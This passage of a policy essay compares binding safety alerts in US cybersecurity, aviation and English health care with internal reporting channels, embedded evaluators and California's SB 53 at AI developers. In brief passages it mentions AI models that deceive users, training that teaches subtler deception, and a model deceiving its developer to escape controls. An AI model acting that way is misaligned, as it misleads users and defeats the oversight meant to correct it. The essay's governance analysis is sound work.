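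*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors with banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The first group had significantly better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis. The usual marks of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly not associated with better results, and some were associated with worse ones.

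That contrast suggests that what the board hears about risk may matter more than how independent its members are. But a board that asks to hear from the risk officer directly is probably more attentive in other ways too, and the study covers only one crisis. Share returns are also an imperfect guide to safety at an AI developer, because outsiders bear much of the harm from a dangerous model, whereas a bank loses its own money on bad loans. A bank's risk officer can therefore benefit shareholders by doing her job, while her counterpart at an AI developer may have to cost shareholders money to do hers.

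Neither study compares risk staff who sit on the trading floor with risk staff in a separate building. Both support giving the head of safety high rank and, more tentatively, a direct line to the board. By that standard, Jain's position in July 2026 looks weak because she was two levels below the chief research officer, although she may have had access to directors that an organisation chart would not show.

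### NASA after Columbia

NASA has tried to combine embedded experts with an independent chain of command. Foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources, which exposed their judgement to pressure over cost and schedule. Engineers' worries had not reached decision-makers with enough force to change the plan, as had also happened with Challenger 17 years earlier.

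The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The programme manager could then no longer grant waivers, including the kind that let the shuttle keep flying with damaged O-rings before 1986.

NASA eventually set up three technical authorities, one each for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. A project's chief engineer works with the project manager every day, but his funding comes from outside the project and his authority comes from NASA's chief engineer, through the research centre that employs him. If he and the manager disagree, either can take the matter up a level.

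Anyone else can use a formal dissent process when they think a decision is serious enough for higher management to review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. Requiring the two sides to do this jointly is useful because a manager can't easily report that an objection has gone away while the objector is present.

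However, the process has a significant gap, because a dissent does not necessarily delay the disputed decision. NASA prefers to settle the dissent before anyone carries out the decision, but its rules let a manager proceed at risk in the meantime if he thinks this is best for the project and informs the next level up. For some decisions, the answer to the dissent could therefore come too late.

In June 2006, at the review before the shuttle's second flight since the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to approve the launch because foam might still come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to fly. The two men accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the mission ended safely. One safe flight doesn't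 prove Griffin right, but he heard the objection from the people who held it, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk, which was not true of the decisions to launch Challenger and Columbia on their final flights.

Later reviews found that the independence was easy to erode. NASA had created the technical authority role to keep technical oversight separate from responsibility for cost and schedule. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (US Government Accountability Office, 2017) found that some officials in the organisation responsible for NASA's new heavy rocket and crew capsule held both duties, so they could end up judging their own work.

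A formal process also can't address a concern that nobody submits. In July 2013 the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano began filling with water during a spacewalk, and he could have drowned. Water had appeared in his helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a leaking drink bag without investigating properly. NASA's investigators found that people had come to regard small amounts of water in a helmet as normal. Flight controllers were also reluctant to formally investigate the first leak because they expected it to take a lot of time and effort. By then, NASA's technical authorities and dissent process had existed for years. Asking only for a short first report, and leaving the analysis to whoever received it, might have protected Parmitano better than another level of appeal.

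## Do compulsory alerts and replies work in other industries?

NASA's dissent process lets a manager carry on while an objection is still open, but central bodies in some other industries can compel action. US government agencies must fix software flaws that a cybersecurity agency lists, airlines must make repairs that a regulator orders, and English hospitals must act on national safety alerts. Coroners in England and Wales can demand a written reply but can't order anyone to act.

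Orders to act seem to get most faults fixed, though often late, and recipients sometimes report a repair as finished when it isn't. Requirements to reply appear to work less well, at least judging by published records. In one large set of coroners' reports, about half of the replies due were missing from the official website.

### Software flaws in US government networks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives that US federal civilian agencies must obey. In 2021 CISA's *BOD 22-01* created a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers were known to have used. To be listed, a flaw needed an official identification number, reliable evidence of an attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer. Agencies then had two weeks to fix it, or six months if the identification number dated from before 2021. CISA could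 shorten either deadline when the danger was grave.

These conditions gave agencies few grounds to object. Attackers have publicly exploited fewer than 4 per cent of all known flaws, according to CISA, so agencies had to work urgently on only a small share of them. The catalogue also included only flaws with a known fix.

CISA granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't apply a fix in time had to take the affected equipment off its network or isolate it so that attackers couldn't easily reach it. Every alert therefore had a safe fallback, even when a fix was impossible. CISA invited agencies that were struggling to comply to discuss other protections and a likely date for the fix. Those discussions could have led to informal exceptions, without the named person who accepts the risk in a formal exception.

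The directive required agencies to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline.

Agencies nevertheless seem to have made most of the required repairs. CISA's *Securing Federal Networks* says that since the 2021 financial year they have fixed 99 per cent of the listed flaws that CISA identified on their internet-facing systems, but it doesn't say how many they fixed on time. According to The Record, CISA official Eric Goldstein told a House of Representatives hearing that the agency had directed more than 12 million repairs in two years. That number can't be turned into a compliance rate without knowing how many repairs were due, and it presumably counts one flaw on a thousand computers as a thousand repairs.

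The best official evidence on deadlines comes from an earlier directive, issued in 2015. The Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that its scans found on their internet-facing systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Information Technology* (2020) that agencies met the deadline for about 2,500 of the 3,600 flaws found over four years, or 69 per cent. Compliance had reached 87 per cent by 2017 but later fell, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown.

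GAO concluded that the directives had often been effective. The agencies had no such deadline before 2015, but the audit had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these flaws the agencies would have fixed anyway.

Two security vendors have published figures on organisations in general, most of which CISA can't command. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, Bitsight found that the median critical flaw in the catalogue was fixed 2.6 times as fast as one outside it, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. The catalogue may have prompted some of that speed, but people also hurry to fix a flaw when they hear that criminals are using it. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and took a median of 43 days. The difference between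 Verizon's 26 per cent and CISA's 99 per cent shouldn't be credited to compulsion, because CISA counted only internet-facing flaws that it had found itself, and counted them as fixed however long the fix took.

### The word "patched"

CISA's scans cover equipment that faces the internet but miss most of what is inside an agency's network, so CISA has often had to rely on what the agency reports. GAO reviewed five directives and found that CISA had confirmed compliance with two by scanning and had relied on agencies' own reports for the other three. CISA said it lacked the tools and staff to check everything. GAO accepted this but wanted CISA to check a selection chosen by risk, and CISA adopted that approach in 2021. The government was also trying to automate the reports on BOD 22-01. The Department of Homeland Security's *FY22-23 Priority Goals* set a target for half of agencies to meet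 the requirement for automated reporting by September 2023.

The checks matter because agencies' replies can be wrong. In September 2025 CISA issued an emergency directive about two flaws in Cisco firewalls that attackers were already using. Agencies had until 2 October to list their devices and say what they had done about each. On 12 November CISA announced that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" after installing versions that were still vulnerable. Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed* quotes CISA as saying it was tracking active exploitation of those versions in federal agencies.

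The agencies' mistaken reports may have been honest. According to SecurityWeek, some agencies couldn't find the latest versions of the software, so an engineer could have installed the newest one she found and recorded the job as done. CISA noticed the mistake by analysing the agencies' own reports, which must have contained more than the word "patched". A form that asks which version is now running, instead of just providing a box to tick, lets someone else check the answer.

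The central body can also fall behind. Another directive required the department to assess the security of the government's most important systems. GAO found that the department completed 61 of 142 required assessments in the 2018 financial year and 73 of 142 in 2019. The department had also consulted the government's standards institute only a week or two before issuing some directives, and hadn't always used the institute's technical comments. A central safety function with the same problems would send product teams orders that it couldn't check and that specialists could have improved.

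### From two weeks to three days

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the directive with BOD 26-04, partly because AI may be shortening the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. Agencies must now ask whether outsiders can reach the equipment, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. A flaw that meets at least three of the criteria gets a three-day deadline, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

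CISA made this workable by letting less urgent repairs wait. When it tried the scheme on one civilian agency's flaws, about 1 per cent needed a repair within three days and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. This resembles the idea of keeping very few alerts at the top level, but CISA tested its scheme on real data before issuing the order.

The old deadline, two weeks after a flaw was listed, would often have fallen after the first attacks, although a repair could still protect an agency that nobody had attacked yet. By CISA's earlier count, attackers were using 42 per cent of the flaws they ever exploited on the day those flaws became public, and half within two days. A three-day deadline leaves a smaller gap. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* explains that, for the worst flaws, agencies must also look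 for signs that somebody has already broken in. After an AI fault, the equivalent would be to search past conversations for parents who received the wrong dose, because repairing the chatbot doesn't help them.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. CISA's Chris Butera thought they could and said this was why the agency hadn't chosen 24 hours. Agencies had 180 days, until early December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is no compliance record yet. CISA was already setting short deadlines in the autumn. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away.

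### Service bulletins and airworthiness directives

When an aircraft manufacturer finds a fault in a model it has already sold, it sends the owners a service bulletin describing the repair. A bulletin is generally advice, even if the manufacturer labels it "mandatory". In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make the repair legally compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. It does so when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Operators then commit a separate violation each time they fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

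Each directive sets its own deadline, which may be a date or a number of flights or flying hours. An emergency directive can require action before the next flight. An owner can propose a different repair or a later date, but the FAA approves the proposal only if it provides an acceptable level of safety. At AI developers, by contrast, an executive may grant an exception by simply accepting the danger. The FAA can also permit an aircraft to fly to the place where mechanics will do the work.

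Fixes to the DC-10's cargo door were advisory at first and became legally binding after a disaster. In June 1972 the door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. FAA staff prepared an airworthiness directive, but the agency's head, John Shaffer, instead reached what became known as a gentlemen's agreement with Jackson McGowen, president of the manufacturer's Douglas division, that the company would deal with the door through service bulletins.

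One of these bulletins called for a support plate to stop ground staff from forcing the door's handle shut when the latches hadn't closed. Later that year the manufacturer delivered an aircraft to Turkish Airlines without the plate, although its records listed the plate as fitted. In March 1974 that aircraft lost its cargo door soon after leaving Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA then issued directives that made the door repairs compulsory.

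A directive in 1972 might have saved them, since legal force would probably have led to more inspections of the door and closer attention to the paperwork. But the records already listed the aircraft as compliant, so an official who didn't inspect the door itself would have cleared it to fly.

A compulsory directive was also not enough to make Southwest Airlines comply. The directive, issued in 2004, required repeated inspections for cracks in the bodies of older Boeing 737s. Southwest flew 46 of these aircraft on nearly 60,000 flights in 2006 and 2007 without all the required inspections. After reporting the lapse to the FAA, it flew them on about 1,450 more flights before completing the overdue inspections. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed an overly close relationship between the airline and the local FAA office, which had let the flights continue. Southwest agreed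 in 2009 to pay $7.5 million.

The case prompted the FAA to check a sample of directives across the industry in 2008, and it found that airlines had complied with about 98 per cent. Agencies did much worse with the 30-day cybersecurity deadline, though the FAA wasn't counting the same thing. Airlines have stronger reasons to comply. They can be fined for every illegal flight, and the repair record must stay with the aircraft, where the next inspector or buyer will look for it.

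### Safety alerts in English hospitals

Hospitals in England used to get safety warnings from many national bodies in many forms. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects them, reported in *Opening the door to change* (2018) that trusts, which run NHS hospitals, were receiving too many safety messages from too many sources. Staff had to work out which were urgent and what each one required.

The NHS introduced National Patient Safety Alerts in November 2019 to replace the earlier mix of alerts for the most serious dangers. Only accredited national bodies can issue them, and only for risks of death or disability that meet a common threshold. Each alert sets out specific actions and a deadline, and a senior executive at the trust has to oversee the response. The trust must either reply that the alert doesn't apply to it or carry out the actions and record them as complete on a national system.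 If it does neither, the Care Quality Commission can take regulatory action.

The weak point is that the trust decides when its own work is complete. The older alerts on nasogastric feeding tubes, which carry food through the nose to the stomach, had already shown the danger. If a tube goes into a lung and nobody notices, the feed can kill the patient. National bodies issued alerts about this in 2005, 2011 and 2013. In a further alert in July 2016, NHS Improvement counted 95 incidents since September 2011 in which liquid had gone into patients' airways through a misplaced tube. The most common error was a doctor misreading an X-ray, and these doctors didn't appear to have had the training that the 2011 alert required. Hospitals' own investigations suggested problems with how they had carried out the earlier alerts.

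NHS Improvement compared those incidents with the more than 3 million tubes used in the same period, a rate of about one in 32,000. The alerts may have prevented many others. The figures show that staff were working without a safeguard that had officially been compulsory for years, but not how many hospitals had wrongly declared the work complete.

Staff training has to be repeated, unlike fitting a steel plate to a cargo door. A hospital could train every doctor on its wards and truthfully mark an alert complete in March, then let new doctors start in August without the training. Repairs to an AI model's behaviour may not last either. The health chatbot may stop giving adult doses to toddlers this week and start again after its next round of training, so the tester needs to repeat the test on every new version.

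### When coroners demand an answer

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. Sometimes an investigation reveals a danger that could kill someone else, such as a hospital ward where nobody checks a certain drug dose. If the coroner believes that somebody should act on the danger, the coroner must by law send a prevention of future deaths report to a person or organisation with the power to do so.

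The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. This is an almost pure "comply or explain" rule. The coroner sets out the concern but doesn't prescribe the remedy, and has no power to check whether an organisation did what it said it would. There is no specific penalty for failing to reply.

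*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 such reports from 2013 to 2022. Many reports went to more than one organisation, so coroners should have received 1,245 replies. The researchers couldn't find 630 of those replies, or 51 per cent, on the judiciary's website. Some of these may have been sent but not published there, so the share never sent is probably lower, but families and other hospitals could not have found them on the website either.

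In 2025, the Chief Coroner, who leads the coroner service, began publishing the names of organisations that hadn't replied to coroners' warnings. This gives organisations a reason to reply, but not necessarily with anything useful. A letter saying "we have reminded staff of our policy" counts as a reply, and so does a detailed plan to replace a dangerous device. The number of replies is therefore a poor measure of how often warnings lead to changes.

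A reasoned refusal can also be the right response. A coroner examines one death in detail and may not know that the obvious remedy would endanger other patients, as the near-hard-stop alerts for warfarin did. An organisation that explains this danger has used the procedure properly, even if it takes none of the action the coroner hoped for.

### The duty to act and the duty to answer

| | CISA's directive of 2021 | US airworthiness directive | National Patient Safety Alert | Prevention of future deaths report |
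|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | CISA | The FAA | An accredited national body | A coroner |
| Who must respond | Civilian government agencies | Whoever operates the aircraft | NHS trusts and other providers it names | Whoever the coroner thinks can act |
| What they owe | A repair | A repair or inspection | The listed actions | A written answer |
| Deadline | Two weeks or six months | Set in each directive | Set in each alert | 56 days |
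| Exception | None, but the agency can disconnect the equipment | Another method or date that the FAA approves | The provider reports that the alert doesn't apply | The reply may refuse, with reasons |
| How anyone checks closure | Scans, automated data and agencies' reports | Maintenance records and inspections | Providers' declarations, with some inspection | The coroner doesn't check |
| Penalty | None | Fines and other enforcement | Possible regulatory action | None specific, though non-responders may be named |
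| Measured result | 99% of internet-facing flaws fixed, with no figure for lateness | About 98% compliance in a 2008 sample | Providers' own declarations | About half of expected replies published, in cases involving medicines |

Readers can't use the last row to rank the four systems, because its figures cover different things (repairs and letters) and come from different sources (the responsible agencies and, for one count, outside researchers). None of the systems was introduced in a way that would let anyone compare similar organisations with and without the duty.

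The table shows that a duty to act depends on knowledge of a remedy, which the issuer may not have. CISA listed a flaw only once a remedy existed, and the FAA usually orders a repair that the manufacturer has already designed. A coroner often knows what went wrong but not how to prevent it across a whole health service. Ordering a particular remedy without that knowledge could do harm, so it makes sense to ask the people who run the service for a plan.

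A duty to answer and a duty to act also fail differently. If an organisation ignores an alert that requires an answer, anyone who checks can see that the answer is missing. If the alert requires a repair, the organisation can report one that never happened, as the DC-10's manufacturer did, and the alert then disappears from the list of open problems. That is arguably worse than not answering, because nobody has a reason to look again. A duty to act therefore needs someone outside the team to check the work, while a duty to answer can work for a while with only a clerk tracking which answers have arrived.

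An AI developer can combine the two duties when a tester has found a danger but not its cause. The product lead must then submit a plan with a remedy she chooses, as a hospital must after a coroner's report, and the product can't launch until someone independent accepts the plan. CISA's rule on disconnecting equipment works similarly when an agency can't make a repair.

### What an AI developer can borrow

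The FAA is independent of the airlines it instructs, and a coroner is independent of the hospital. A central safety team inside an AI developer reports to the same chief executive as the product team. The chief executive can cut the safety team's budget, appoint someone more agreeable to run it, or change the rule that makes its alerts binding. A developer that copied the form of an airworthiness directive would still lack that independence, and for some disputes a legal duty to answer an outside body may be the only substitute.

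CISA is a closer model for a developer's central team than the FAA is, because it belongs to the same government as the agencies it instructs. It couldn't punish those agencies under the 2021 directive, but most of them still fixed most of the flaws it found. Its authority came from a law that none of them could rewrite, though much of its daily influence probably came from a public list of flaws, a deadline for each one and scans that showed which agencies were late. A developer could give its central team all three right away. Staff who aren't allowed to see the details of a dangerous flaw could still see that an alert exists, who must respond and whether the response is overdue.

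AI developers face harder repairs. A single update can usually fix a firewall flaw on every copy, but engineers may not know why a model deceives its users, and training it to stop can teach it to deceive them less obviously. If an alert required a complete fix within three days, product teams would often be unable to comply and would learn to report success anyway. A more realistic alert would require containment by the deadline and a repair once someone can show that one works. Containment could mean switching off a feature, cutting off a model's internet access or returning to the previous version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update.

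Containment also depends on a reliable list of what is running, which OpenAI lacked in July 2026. Agencies can't disconnect servers they have forgotten about, so CISA's 2026 directive orders them to identify and label all their publicly exposed equipment.

AI products also change faster than aircraft. An aircraft design may fly for 40 years, so a directive that will apply to thousands of aircraft is worth months of work. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. Under a coroner's 56-day deadline, a product team could replace a model before answering an alert about it, then close the alert because the old model was gone. The alert should instead be tied to the behaviour it describes and stay open until a successor model passes the same test.

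An AI developer, however, can check whether an alert has been resolved more easily than any of the four systems can. The FAA can't look inside every aircraft and CISA can't scan every internal network, but a central safety team with its own access to a model can ask it the original questions, along with some rephrased versions, and see the answers that afternoon.

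## What can force a response when a product team does not act?

Suppose a tester at Anthropic finds that a product team has switched off a filter that keeps the company's models from helping people make biological weapons. She sends an alert, and nobody replies. Eventually the team's manager tells her that the filter was blocking legitimate scientists and that he will look at it next month. Without stop authority, she can't settle the matter herself and has to find someone who can make the company respond.

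The case is invented, but her options would be real. She could report a violation of company rules internally, talk to outside evaluators working at the company, or go to a state official who can take the company to court. Each successive option is further removed from the people she is complaining about, but tends to take longer.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic gives employees three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A report about the missing filter belongs in the third channel, because Anthropic has promised in that policy to maintain protections like this filter.

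The tester can begin with an informal question. Anthropic added this option to its noncompliance policy, which it gave to staff in February 2026 and published in March. An informal conversation doesn't trigger an investigation, so it suits someone who isn't sure anyone has broken a rule. But the tester may leave believing she has reported the problem, while the person she spoke to thinks she only wanted advice. That person should probably end the conversation by asking her, in writing, whether she wants to make a formal report.

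A formal report does trigger an investigation. The tester can sign it or stay anonymous. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. She can also choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. She may need a recipient other than the RSO, because the RSO approves launches and could have approved the one she is worried about.

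In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach in proportion to its seriousness, and record what it found. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate, so executives can't hide a complaint from the board by dismissing it. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public. It also promises to protect anyone who files a report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

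Investigations have no fixed deadline. This weakens the promise of prompt notice, because the board is entitled to it only after the company has substantiated the report. If the tester files her report just after a quarterly update and the investigation is slow, the directors might not hear of it for three months. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the product team to switch the filter back on in the meantime.

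The investigators also decide only whether anyone broke the policy. If the chief executive and the RSO had heard the tester's objection and approved the launch anyway, they would have followed the procedure, so her report would presumably fail however dangerous the model was. AIWI stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote.

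Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort. It could promise anyone who files a report a written answer within ten working days, and send the board any report still open after 30. If a report is about a missing safeguard, Anthropic could also require the team to restore it until the investigation ends, which would make the report work like a binding alert.

### The channels at OpenAI and Google

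OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs employees who think someone has broken the framework to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in 2024 and which covers much more than AI safety. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take proportionate action on any it substantiates. That is close to Anthropic's wording, but OpenAI's framework does not include a quarterly report to the board. OpenAI's directors can ask for information at any time, but they would have to suspect a problem before they thought to ask about a particular complaint.

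Google's public code of conduct lets employees report possible violations through a helpline, anonymously if they wish, and forbids retaliation against them. But the code is general, covering matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest, so a researcher whose alert about a model has gone unanswered may struggle to say which part of it anyone has violated.

OpenAI and Google accept a wider range of complaints than Anthropic, which covers only one kind but tells employees more about what will happen to a complaint. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a complaint has merit either work for the company or answer to it.

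### Auditors and compliance reviews

An internal auditor might find the unanswered alert even if nobody complains. Schuett (2023) proposes that AI developers have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Its staff could, for example, take 40 alerts from the last quarter and check each for a reply, a decision and evidence of closure, without judging whether the filter was necessary. Schuett thinks such a team could identify risk management that doesn't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the dangers, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

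Schuett accepts that this might not be enough. Auditors can recommend a change but can't order one, and few of them know much about advanced AI. They also work from records, so they would miss an alert that someone raised only in conversation. Auditing would help more at a company that loses alerts through disorganisation, as OpenAI seems to have done before the Hugging Face breach, than at one where the chief executive had read the alert and rejected it.

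Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported in October 2024 that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval for evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. The extension may well have been sensible, and few companies would have disclosed a three-day delay. But the company itself found the breach, decided how serious it was and then relaxed the rule, so an employee who had correctly complained about the late evaluations would have seen the deadline extended rather than enforced.

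About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could discover that nobody had investigated the tester's report. But the review covers only procedure, so Anthropic would pass if it investigated promptly and reached an unsound conclusion. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review, and no result appears to be public.

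### The September promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. According to the text quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

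Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and doesn't give employees a right to an answer. Its main effect so far may have been to put political pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI to keep promises they had already made. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI publicly said its new assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

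Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything, except users' data, legal matters and details of how the company builds its models. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can ask for redactions in a few categories the two agreed on in advance.

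The tester could therefore tell METR that nobody had answered her alert, and METR could look for other unanswered alerts and publish what it found. It might not do so, because six people have to cover the whole company and an unanswered alert may not be their priority.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He is right about the authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank can't remove them. Expelling METR would still hurt Anthropic, because METR could tell the public what had happened. The more likely danger is that evaluators who want to keep their access will soften their reports a little.

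A different concern is that embedded evaluators may depend financially on the companies they assess. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. But someone has to pay evaluators, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. One way to separate an evaluator's income from the company it assesses would be for all the developers to pay into a common fund.

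OpenAI announced its programme a month after Anthropic's, with narrower projects. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

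thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's pledge. All four could therefore do excellent work without noticing that a product team had ignored an alert. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, would come closer, because it would cover how test results influence decisions to release models.

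Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a useful protection that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether it found no problem or couldn't look for one. But an employee who wants to tell the assessors about an ignored alert has reason to hesitate. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn told CNBC they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

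| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators named | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Announced progress | METR had begun to get access by 15 October | The company had signed agreements by 16 November |
| Length | "Ongoing", according to the pledge | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Do they check that the company keeps its own safety commitments? | Yes, according to the pledge | No, according to thezvi |
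| Can they order the company to act? | No | No |

### California's duty to send updates

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, can require a company to respond even when it would prefer not to. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must let certain employees anonymously report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees don't need to show that anyone broke a rule, though they can also report violations of SB 53. Allowing reports of danger closes part of the gap in Anthropic's own channel, since a launch can follow every company procedure and still be dangerous.

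The company must then give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and its response, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in the report. These duties go beyond protecting the employee by requiring the company to reply to her. However, "we are still investigating" would count as an update, and the company could send that every month while the filter stayed off.

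The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a tester on a central safety team but may not include a product engineer, who might see the same fault first. Late amendments also removed protections for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

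An employee can also take her concern straight to the attorney general, and the company isn't allowed to punish her for it. If she sues over a violation of these protections and wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, according to a bill digest published by CalMatters. She may also have to sue to get her monthly updates, because SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't cover failing to send them.

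Those offences include a company's failure to follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. This may be the part of the law most useful to safety staff. If a company's framework required product teams to answer an alert within two days, failing to answer one in that time would violate state law.

Companies have a good reason not to commit to a precise deadline, because they risk penalties every time they miss it. A developer that promises only to "consider concerns appropriately" is almost impossible to catch breaking its promise. Companies can also keep their stricter promises out of the documents they use to comply with the law. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework in the same way. The tester could therefore prove that Anthropic had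 broken its Responsible Scaling Policy without proving that it had broken California's law.

The attorney general might still argue that the company had misled the public, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That would be harder to prove than a missed deadline, since the law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The legislature could make enforcement easier by requiring every framework to state how quickly product teams must answer an alert, so that careful companies would not take on more legal risk than careless ones.

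The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it. In the earlier invented example, delaying a launch by a week cost $1 million, so even a company sure to be fined the maximum would lose only as much as it would by waiting a week. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably worry these companies more.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An ignored alert doesn't count as an incident, because most of the law's definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a hacking test,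 so it isn't obvious that OpenAI had to report it under SB 53.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will be anonymized and will leave out complaints that stayed inside the companies, but it could provide the first official count of warnings from safety staff at AI developers.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

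The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. They also agree to give the people in these roles enough resources. If they keep these promises, the tester should at least be able to find out who is responsible for her alert.

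The same companies promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk, to tell them about the whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. Under the code, a sign of a healthy culture is that employees use internal channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports, but the code sets no deadline for acting.

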